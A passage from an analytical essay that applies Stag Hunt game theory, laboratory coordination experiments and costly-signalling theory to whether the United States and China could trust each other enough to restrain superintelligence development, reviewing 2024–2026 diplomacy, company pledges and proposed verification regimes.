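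In Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10 percent risk of losing control, the previous section's payoffs of 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0 mean that each country must be at least 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent, confident that its rival will show restraint. More generally, if the risk is r whether one country races or both do, this threshold is (1 − r)/(1 + r). A 1 percent risk requires 98 percent confidence, and the threshold falls to 50 percent only when the risk reaches one third. The risk would have to be 80 percent for the threshold to match the 11 percent in the printed table. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The game would indeed still be a Stag Hunt, but a country with a mild preference for restraint would need to be almost certain that its rival will also hold back.

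Gan's formulas give a similar result. In the Stag Hunt version, the payoffs are C = 2.5, T = 2.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.4. R − S is therefore 0.6 and C − T is 0.3, so each country needs 67 percent confidence. That version sets the risk at 0.4, and the table below raises it. The last column assumes that a country considers losing to its rival as bad as extinction, which lowers S to −0.2, the cost of pausing.

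| Risk of catastrophe, whether one country races or both | Threshold with Gan's value for S | Threshold if losing is as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 32% |

Greater danger can quickly reduce the need for trust, as Katzke and Futerman expect. But weak verification would be enough only if both governments put the chance of a race ending in catastrophe near or above 50 percent. Amodei and Musk's estimates of 10 percent or more would not be enough on their own to convince a government that the risk is that high.

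### The better outcome and the safer choice

A country can use a threshold to decide what to do once it has estimated p, but estimating p is difficult because the rival's choice depends on what the rival expects the first country to do. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two principles for predicting which equilibrium rational players will reach.

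Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which in a Stag Hunt is always mutual restraint because C is greater than R. When both players have the same payoffs, risk dominance selects the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to restrain or race. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant if the threshold is below 50 percent, and racing is if it is above. Both principles favour restraint in the printed version of Katzke and Futerman's game. They conflict in the version where S is −10 and in the game adapted from Gan.

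Countries with different payoffs have different thresholds. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than 100 percent, according to the definition in Yildiz's *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Suppose the United States needs 11 percent confidence and China, which fears being left behind much more, needs 58 percent. These add up to 69 percent, so restraint is still risk-dominant. China needs a good deal of trust, but it has good reason to expect American restraint because the United States needs so little.

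Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. One argument for this ranking is that players who know they would agree to cooperate if they could talk should be able to cooperate without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. Their example is a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs a large sum if the stranger declines. They believe many people would hesitate to accept, even if they could talk to the stranger first.

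### Doubts about doubts

In the games so far, both countries know the payoffs exactly. Real governments would have to estimate them, and each would be unsure what the other had concluded. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) study "global games", in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They prove that when two players have two choices each, rational players must make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

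In a simple model from research on stag hunts, mutual restraint is worth 1, restraining alone is worth 0, and racing is worth x whatever the rival does. A government therefore does better by restraining only if the probability that its rival will restrain is greater than x. Each government makes its own estimate of x, which could be up to 0.05 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. A government whose estimate is above 1 will race even if it is certain that its rival will restrain.

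Now suppose Washington's estimate is 0.95. It would prefer mutual restraint, but it needs to be 95 percent confident that Beijing will hold back. There is a one-in-eight chance that Beijing's estimate is above 1, in which case Beijing will race. Washington can therefore be at most 87.5 percent confident, so it races.

If Washington's estimate is 0.90, Beijing's cannot be above 1, so Washington is sure that Beijing would also prefer mutual restraint. But there is a one-in-eight chance that Beijing's estimate is above 0.95, in which case Beijing will race because it does not trust Washington enough, as the last paragraph showed. Washington can again be at most 87.5 percent confident that Beijing will hold back, when it needs to be 90 percent confident. It therefore races because Beijing may doubt Washington's restraint. At a slightly lower estimate, Washington races because Beijing may think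 that Washington doubts Beijing's restraint.

This chain continues in smaller and smaller steps until the estimate reaches 0.5. A government whose estimate is exactly on the line between racing and restraining thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be on either side, so it is 50 percent confident that its rival will restrain. That is too little confidence to justify restraint if x is above 0.5 and more than enough if x is below it. The same reasoning works upwards from estimates below 0, at which a government would restrain whatever its rival did, so all estimates below 0.5 lead to restraint.

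Neither government in this example is hostile or irrational, which is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that two states could trust each other enough simply by showing they were reliably rational. When the threshold is above 50 percent, being rational may lead two states with slightly different information to race.

More players make restraint harder still. In the stag-hunt version, if all n players must restrain for any of them to benefit, van Damme and Carlsson's result implies that they will race whenever x is above 1/n. If racing is worth 0.4, two players would restrain but three would race. This matters if companies or other countries can decide for themselves whether to race.

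The result also depends on where the doubts come from. Both governments in the example are estimating the same quantity, so a high estimate in Washington is a reason to expect a high one in Beijing. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. If Beijing had a 5 percent chance of being tempted in this way, independent of Washington's, mutual restraint could survive at any threshold up to 95 percent. A domestic political crisis might create an independent temptation like this. Doubts about how dangerous superintelligence would be are more like those in the example, because evidence that changed one government's mind would probably reach the other.

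Public information can also change the outcome. Yildiz shows that when the players' shared information is precise enough relative to their private information, either choice can prevail, depending on what both believed at the start. When it is even more precise, both equilibria become possible again. So two governments might hold back even at a threshold above 50 percent if they already agreed that a race would be very dangerous and both knew that they agreed.

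In another version, where the players do not know how large a surprise to expect, Yildiz finds that a large shift in favour of cooperation can make cooperation the only rational choice, provided it is also risk-dominant. A serious AI accident might therefore lead both countries to choose restraint if it lowered their thresholds far enough. Without such a shock, they could keep racing even though restraint had become the safer choice.

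### Stag Hunts in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to play Stag Hunts. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments in which 970 participants played without communicating. The paper reports 100 percent minus the confidence threshold, which is how much doubt a stag hunter can tolerate. Participants chose stag more often when the threshold was lower, and the effect grew as they gained experience. But the threshold left much unexplained. In versions with thresholds between 50 and 90 percent, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

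*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) reports one of the eight experiments. Its 192 participants, in groups of eight, played 75 rounds with partners drawn at random from their group. All three versions of the game had a threshold of 80 percent, but the penalty for a wrong choice varied. If the difference between mutual stag and mutual hare is set to 1, a player who hunted the stag alone lost 0.36, 0.8 or 8 compared with choosing hare. By the eighth round, 71 percent chose stag in the version with the smallest loss (a figure that includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs), 55 percent in the middle one and 31 percent in the one with the largest. The formula gives the same threshold for all three, but people were much more cautious when they could lose more from being let down than they could gain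 from cooperating.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment with a wider range of thresholds. In the main version, 70 students at Brown University played 16 different Stag Hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Players always earned 90 points for mutual stag (C) and 60 for mutual hare (R), while T and S varied. The table shows seven of the 16 games.

| T | S | Threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
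|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself as states watch each other keep an agreement. This happened among students in the game with a 24 percent threshold, where cooperation became almost universal. But distrust reinforced itself in the game with a 67 percent threshold (the same as in the version of Gan's game above), where the share of students choosing stag fell from 44 percent at the start to 10 percent at the end.

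Risk dominance predicted students' choices poorly in games with thresholds near 50 percent. Stag was risk-dominant at 47 percent, yet most students ended up choosing hare. At 43 percent, one group reached more than 90 percent stag while another fell below 20 percent in the same game. Students also chose stag more often in the game with an 80 percent threshold than in several with lower thresholds, perhaps because a student who hunted stag alone still got 40 points.

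Fear of gambling does not seem to explain these results. Another 70 students played for lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and by the last round their choices did not differ significantly from the first group's. The setting had a larger effect. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave new participants only one game to play, many more chose stag. In a game with a 62 percent threshold, cooperation grew with experience and reached high levels, even though hare was risk-dominant. Students who played all 16 games chose stag more often in the first round when a game appeared on the screen near others with low thresholds. This suggests that a government's willingness to show restraint could depend partly on how its other dealings with the rival are going.

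An adviser can learn from these experiments that a lower threshold makes cooperation more likely, but not what share of governments would show restraint at a threshold of 58 or 67 percent. The students could see every payoff on a screen, and they risked little. Hunting alone cost them at most 50 points, worth $17.50, and only if the computer picked that game for payment. A government that showed restraint alone might lose its independence, and the experiment by Battalio and colleagues suggests that larger losses could make it more cautious than the students were.

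With eight players and 75 rounds, each pair in that experiment met about 11 times on average. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, stag was more common in experiments where the same people met more often. The United States and China also deal with each other repeatedly, so they have chances to build trust that strangers do not. But students who were let down could try something else in the next round. If superintelligence gave its first builder a decisive advantage, a country that had wrongly trusted its rival would not get another chance.

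Trust built in one game may also fail to transfer to another. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (2017) reports an experiment in which people who had cooperated in a repeated Stag Hunt did not carry that cooperation over to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. So if the United States and China kept an agreement to warn each other about AI accidents, that would be weak evidence that either would respect a limit on frontier development when it could gain by breaking it.

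## How each side can learn the other's intentions

Suppose Washington needs to be 67 percent confident that Beijing will hold back, as in one version of Gan's game, but is only 50 percent confident. To raise that confidence, Beijing could promise restraint or take a step that a government planning to race would not take. Promises can help two countries that already know they are in a Stag Hunt, but they are much less useful to a country that is trying to find out whether its rival is in one.

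### What a promise is worth

The economist Robert Aumann questioned the value of such promises in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his game, C = 9, T = 8, R = 7 and S = 0, so to cooperate, a player must be 87.5 percent confident that the other will too. Suppose each player promises to cooperate before they choose. The other's cooperation raises a player's payoff from 0 to 9 if they plan to cooperate, and from 7 to 8 if they plan to defect. They would make the promise either way, so the other player learns nothing from it.

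The objection applies whenever T is greater than R, as in most of the AI games so far. In the Stag Hunt version of Gan's game, a country that races gets 2.2 if its rival holds back and 1.0 if its rival races, so it would want to talk its rival into restraint even if it had already decided to race.

One reply is that a player in a Stag Hunt who promises to cooperate and expects to be believed has no reason to lie. If the other player cooperates, keeping the promise brings 9 and breaking it brings 8. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would still do a lot to help the players cooperate.

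In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross used a laboratory experiment to test how communication affects cooperation. Participants could make a safe choice worth 800 points whatever their partner did, or a risky one worth 1,000 points if their partner also took the risk and nothing otherwise. The risky choice therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 80 percent likely to take the risk too. Without communication, 97 percent of pairs in the later rounds both played safe, and no pair both took the risk. When one partner could first send a nonbinding message about what they intended to do, 53 percent of pairs both took the risk. When both partners could, 91 percent did.

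Two messages probably worked better than one because the sender of a single message still has to guess whether the other person believed it. If the same is true of governments, a joint declaration should achieve more than an announcement by one side.

The experiment does not fully answer Aumann's argument. The safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did, so a participant who planned to play safe gained nothing by misleading a partner. Gary Charness used payoffs like Aumann's in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Messages still greatly increased cooperation when senders wrote them before choosing a move, but helped less when senders chose first.

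All these participants could see their partner's payoffs, so they knew that a partner who expected cooperation would gain by cooperating too. Governments do not have that information, and a rival that prefers racing alone to mutual restraint would send the same friendly message as one that prefers restraint, then race.

### Steps that an exploiter would refuse

Political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states can overcome this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his theory, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival (C > T), and an untrustworthy state, here called an exploiter, prefers the reverse. A state doesn't know which kind its rival is. It can reassure its rival by making a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would accept and an exploiter would not. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can often build cooperation this way even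 if they begin with little trust.

His main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, but one that only wanted security could do without them.

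A step shows good intentions only if its burden falls mainly on a state that intends to race. With Gan's original payoffs, an exploiter that persuades its rival to hold back gets 3.2 instead of 1.0, a gain of 2.2. With the Stag Hunt payoffs, a trustworthy state gets 2.5 instead of 1.0, a gain of only 1.5. If the step needed to win trust lowered both states' payoffs by 1.8, only the exploiter would take it. Inspections can burden the exploiter more, because they are a nuisance to a country with no secret project but could deprive a cheat of everything it hoped to win.

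The effect of a step on the rival's belief follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is trustworthy. China then takes a step that 80 percent of trustworthy states would take and 20 percent of exploiters would take. Washington should now believe that China is trustworthy with probability

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

How much the odds change depends only on the ratio of 80 to 20 percent. If trustworthy states are four times as likely as untrustworthy ones to take a step, seeing a state take it multiplies the odds that the state is trustworthy by four, here from 1:1 to 4:1. The table applies the same rule to other invented cases, all starting from 50 percent.

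| Step | Trustworthy states that would take it | Exploiters that would take it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise that costs nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Joining a round of talks | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The step in the example | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A step that almost no exploiter would take | 60% | 5% | 92% |

A country also reveals something about its intentions by refusing. If China declined to take the step in the example, Washington's belief should fall to 20 percent. A country that begins with more suspicion needs more evidence, since the same step would raise a belief of 20 percent to only 50 percent.

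A trustworthy rival may still race out of fear, so believing that a rival is trustworthy is different from expecting it to hold back. If Washington is 80 percent sure that China is trustworthy, and thinks a trustworthy China would hold back nine times out of ten, it is 72 percent confident that China will hold back. That is enough if the threshold for cooperating is 67 percent. If a trustworthy China would hold back only eight times out of ten, Washington's confidence falls to 64 percent and it should race. Washington therefore has to reassure Beijing to become more confident that Beijing will hold back.

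### The diplomatic record

By this measure, most of what the two governments have done about AI since 2024 is weak evidence of either side's intentions. In May 2024, officials met in Geneva for the first intergovernmental talks on AI. They discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A government planning to race would also have attended, if only to learn what the other side knew.

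In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua essayists, calls this a clear red line. The agreement may well make nuclear war less likely, but it is weak evidence of what either side intends to do about frontier AI. No government wants software to launch its missiles, so an exploiter could agree to this as easily as a trustworthy state.

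Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue on AI. The two sides held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round. Discussing AI within trade talks makes any concession harder to interpret. If China offers something on AI while also bargaining over tariffs and chips, Washington cannot easily tell whether Beijing is worried about AI or wants a better trade deal.

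At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another meeting by November. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two sides are discussing limits on superintelligence.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Setting up a channel is easy, but a government that used it to report losing control of a model would reveal how advanced the model was and how badly its safeguards had failed. The first honest report would therefore be better evidence of a government's intentions than the agreement to create the channel.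 Silence would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that a government was hiding an incident.

The channel could still help governments that do not trust each other. Xiao Qian, another of the Tsinghua essayists, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could stop such a crisis, even though it would not show that either country was willing to limit its own AI.

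Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Unlike a promise, a shared test for dangerous behaviour could change what a government wants, even if it revealed nothing about the rival's intentions. Chinese researchers could run an American test on their own models and judge the results for themselves. If the results led a government to put the risk from a lone racer at 40 percent instead of 20, Gan's formulas would place it in a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. For this to work, though, each side would have to share its most revealing tests, which might also show how capable its best models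 were.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but vaguer. The two governments did not put it in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.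 A rival could break a promise like this without anyone noticing, so a country that planned to exploit the other would give up very little by making it.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced, so an adviser should not count it as evidence either way. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the talks take up a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would slow a racing country, so a government's willingness to accept them would reveal more about its intentions than its willingness to meet.

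The number of meetings can make the record look stronger than it is, because a government that attends one meeting for show will probably attend the next for the same reason. If each round of talks were independent evidence of the strength shown in the table, ten rounds would raise a belief of 50 percent to about 63 percent. Because the rounds are not independent, the actual increase should be smaller.

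### What each government says it wants

Chinese experts often present AI as a shared danger. Xiao wants the two countries to expand expert talks on frontier risks, improve communication about major incidents, and discuss evaluation and safety testing together. Sun hopes they can come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and not just competitors. Both describe loss of control or AI-assisted biological threats as problems no country can solve alone. Neither proposes limiting frontier development, and Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks because mutual transparency about strategic weapons is so difficult.

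These experts are not the Chinese government, but Xi has said similar things in public. In Shenzhen, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

American officials have some reason to discount such statements. If China is behind, it would gain from an American slowdown whether or not it planned to slow down itself, so Aumann's objection applies. Xiao also asks Washington to stop viewing AI governance through "technological containment". Someone who wants cooperation could make that request, but so could someone who mainly wants better access to American chips.

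Chinese officials have a similar reason to distrust American proposals. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported that China's commerce ministry called rules of this kind an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. An official who believes this may see any American offer to limit AI as the same policy in a friendlier form, and a more suspicious official may think the leading country wants to stop the race while it is ahead.

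Whether a limit would be a trap depends on what it limits. If both countries had to stop adding compute, the one with more compute would keep its lead. But if neither could build models above a certain level of capability, the leader would have to stop first and the other could catch up. An American offer to limit capability would therefore be better evidence of good faith than an offer to limit compute, because a government that wanted to preserve its lead would be less likely to propose a capability limit.

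Trump has made no such offer. In September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. VOA reported that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people have to watch the technology and be careful with it. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

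By Aumann's reasoning, Beijing should take these refusals more seriously than a promise. A government that planned to race would gain by pretending it was ready to stop, so one that openly refuses is probably not trying to lull its rival. Trump could be exaggerating to please voters and investors, or to get better terms for agreeing later. Even so, Beijing currently has little reason to put the probability of American restraint above 50 percent.

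That could change with American politics. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor could be more willing to stop. But a successor could also abandon anything Trump agreed to, so a Chinese adviser has to consider both what American intentions are now and how long they will last.

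### Is China racing at all?

Some Americans assume that China is trying to build superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, such a programme could start a race to build it.

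Those who doubt that China is racing point out that its government emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption, including more than 70 percent by 2027 for products such as smart devices and AI agents, but set no date for superintelligence. On this view, Beijing cares more about factories and public services than about being first to build the most powerful system.

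However, some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Lu Chuanying, who also contributed to the Tsinghua collection, describes general intelligence as a political and economic issue of "paramount strategic importance" and doubts that the state can limit itself to supporting or regulating its development. These statements show that people close to Chinese policy take the technology seriously, but not that the government has decided to race for it.

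China's behaviour is hard to interpret because it has fewer advanced chips, so a slow pace could reflect either restraint or a lack of means. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced it could buy under licence. Low orders might suggest that China is not racing as fast as it can, but a country planning a longer race might also refuse the chips to build an industry that Washington could not cut off. Such orders are therefore about as likely from an exploiter as from a trustworthy state.

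The United States would learn more about China's intentions from what China did after its chip supply improved. If China then used most of its new compute to run existing models and left the largest training runs to others, a lack of chips could no longer explain its restraint. But this evidence would arrive only once China was better able to race, when misjudging its intentions would do the United States more harm.

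### Promises between companies

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

This is how a player in a Stag Hunt would behave if it did not expect others to cooperate. But an exploiter could adopt the same policy, since it can always claim that its competitors are too close. The condition also makes a pause unlikely when it would matter most. If two companies are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, neither will pause, however dangerous both think their models are.

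Beijing could conclude from the change that Anthropic is less likely to stop as Chinese developers get closer, if it counts them as competitors. Beijing can also see that a company may withdraw a voluntary pledge when keeping it becomes burdensome. The earlier pledge would have been strong evidence of restraint if Anthropic had kept it while its competitors caught up.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

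The exchange resembles the first stage of reassurance in Kydd's theory. Anthropic chose a step it could risk taking alone, since admitting evaluators might take time and reduce its secrecy but would not let a competitor destroy it. OpenAI then had an easy way to reciprocate. A pause would have been much harder to begin this way, because the first company to stop could lose its customers before it found out whether anyone would follow.

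Beijing can learn less from the pledges about the US government's intentions. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but neither company has promised in these pledges to stop training if they do. A company also can't promise that Washington will hold back, and Washington might even press it to continue. Amodei's record is also mixed from a Chinese point of view, given his hope for an "eternal 1991".

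Beijing has one reason to give the companies' behaviour some weight. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, which a state sends to influence an observer, from indices, which are evidence the observer believes the state is not manipulating. Anthropic and OpenAI were not mainly addressing China when they agreed to admit evaluators. If the evaluators then slowed a profitable release, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American developers took the danger seriously, because staging such a delay for a foreign audience would be expensive. They would find a report that everything was safe harder to believe, unless their own experts could check it.

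## What to promise and how to check it

When Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of major military operations, neither government explained how anyone would check. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of such a promise. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

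The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove them wrong. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

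The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but had trouble convincing Soviet scientists that it had. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he toured their sites in December 1991 and found none. It is hard to know how far such fears drove the Soviet programme, since a government that simply wanted the weapons could have used the fears as an excuse. Inspections would have helped in either case, because they could have reassured a frightened Soviet leadership or exposed one that wanted the weapons regardless.

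### How much inspectors should see

Inspections can also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them. They find this problem in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

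Iraq had good reason to worry about the United Nations weapons inspectors. In 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how to train a better model, find a weakness in the site's security, or work out which equipment to attack first. An American inspector in China could do the same. If either country also threatened to attack the other's compute, the inspections that supported the agreement would help it choose targets. An adviser therefore needs to propose limits that inspectors can check without learning much else.

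### Two agreements compared

Two groups have worked out full agreements. The AI Futures Project released one of them, Plan A, in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A is written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The other comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades.

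| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The pace of progress, on a schedule that both governments agree | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What it allows | New training in open, audited data centres | Use of existing models, smaller training runs and narrow AI such as self-driving cars |
| Who declares compute | Countries declare about 99 percent of the world's AI compute | Owners report their chips, and police and intelligence agencies look for the rest |
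| Who inspects | Auditors from both governments, and the public | Inspectors for a coalition led by both governments, which also keep their own checks |
| How long it lasts | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Who keeps the lead | Companies in other countries catch up | The United States gives up its lead |

The MIRI limits depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using R1 itself. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

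If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level. A thousand chips would reach the banned level in a month. The agreement could therefore still work if a server or two went unnoticed, but not if a data centre did.

Better training methods would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²², which 16 chips could perform in ten weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research, though its authors say they dislike doing so.

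Plan A allows much more research but makes it public. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres only run approved models for customers. Research data centres can train new models, and almost all of their code, experiments and algorithms are public. The finished models' weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to copy a model) stay secret. To protect them, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second. Copying a trillion-byte model at that speed would take about 12 days, so the cap gives guards time to notice a theft but would not prevent a slow one.

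This is an unusual answer to Coe and Vaynman's dilemma. An inspector cannot steal an algorithm that everyone already has, but a secret project can use it too. The plan includes very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak: 67 percent under full openness, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a guarded site and published redacted reports, and 14 percent if the researchers could not leave. It still recommends openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects.

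A complete ban on large-scale AI research would need less intrusive inspections than either proposal. The same supplement notes that declarations and physical inspections could enforce such a ban without anyone looking at the algorithms. Once an agreement permits some training, inspectors have to look more closely to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Even the MIRI draft has this problem, because it allows medium-sized training runs and inspectors have to confirm that those runs use only approved methods.

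The proposals also differ in who is in charge. The MIRI draft creates an executive council that begins with the United States and China and can admit other powerful states. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what it is doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both would eventually need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint one.

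Plan A also relies on threats, so it is not a test of assurance alone. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that each country could disable the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. The MIRI draft likewise allows its members to escalate from sanctions to disrupting a violator's project.

### Counting chips, watching sites and checking their work

How good do the checks have to be? Suppose Washington is 50 percent confident that Beijing is keeping the agreement and needs to be 67 percent confident. A check that catches a cheat with probability d, and never accuses an honest country, raises Washington's confidence after a clean report to

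0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − d))

This reaches 67 percent when d is 0.5, so a check that missed half of all cheating would be enough. That supports Katzke and Futerman's view that verification can be far from perfect. But the check would have to catch 88 percent of cheating if Washington began only 20 percent confident, and about 95 percent if Washington began 50 percent confident and needed to be 95 percent confident.

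Several weak checks can amount to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all cheating together catch about 88 percent. However, a secret site would defeat inspections, training records and reports from the chips, so those three checks are not independent.

| Check | What it shows | What it misses | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips each owner has | Chips sold before the count began, and what any chip is doing | Governments could start now |
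| Satellites and power monitoring | Large sites and how much electricity they use | Smaller sites, and the work inside large ones | In use |
| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Undeclared sites | Governments could start now, if they admit inspectors |
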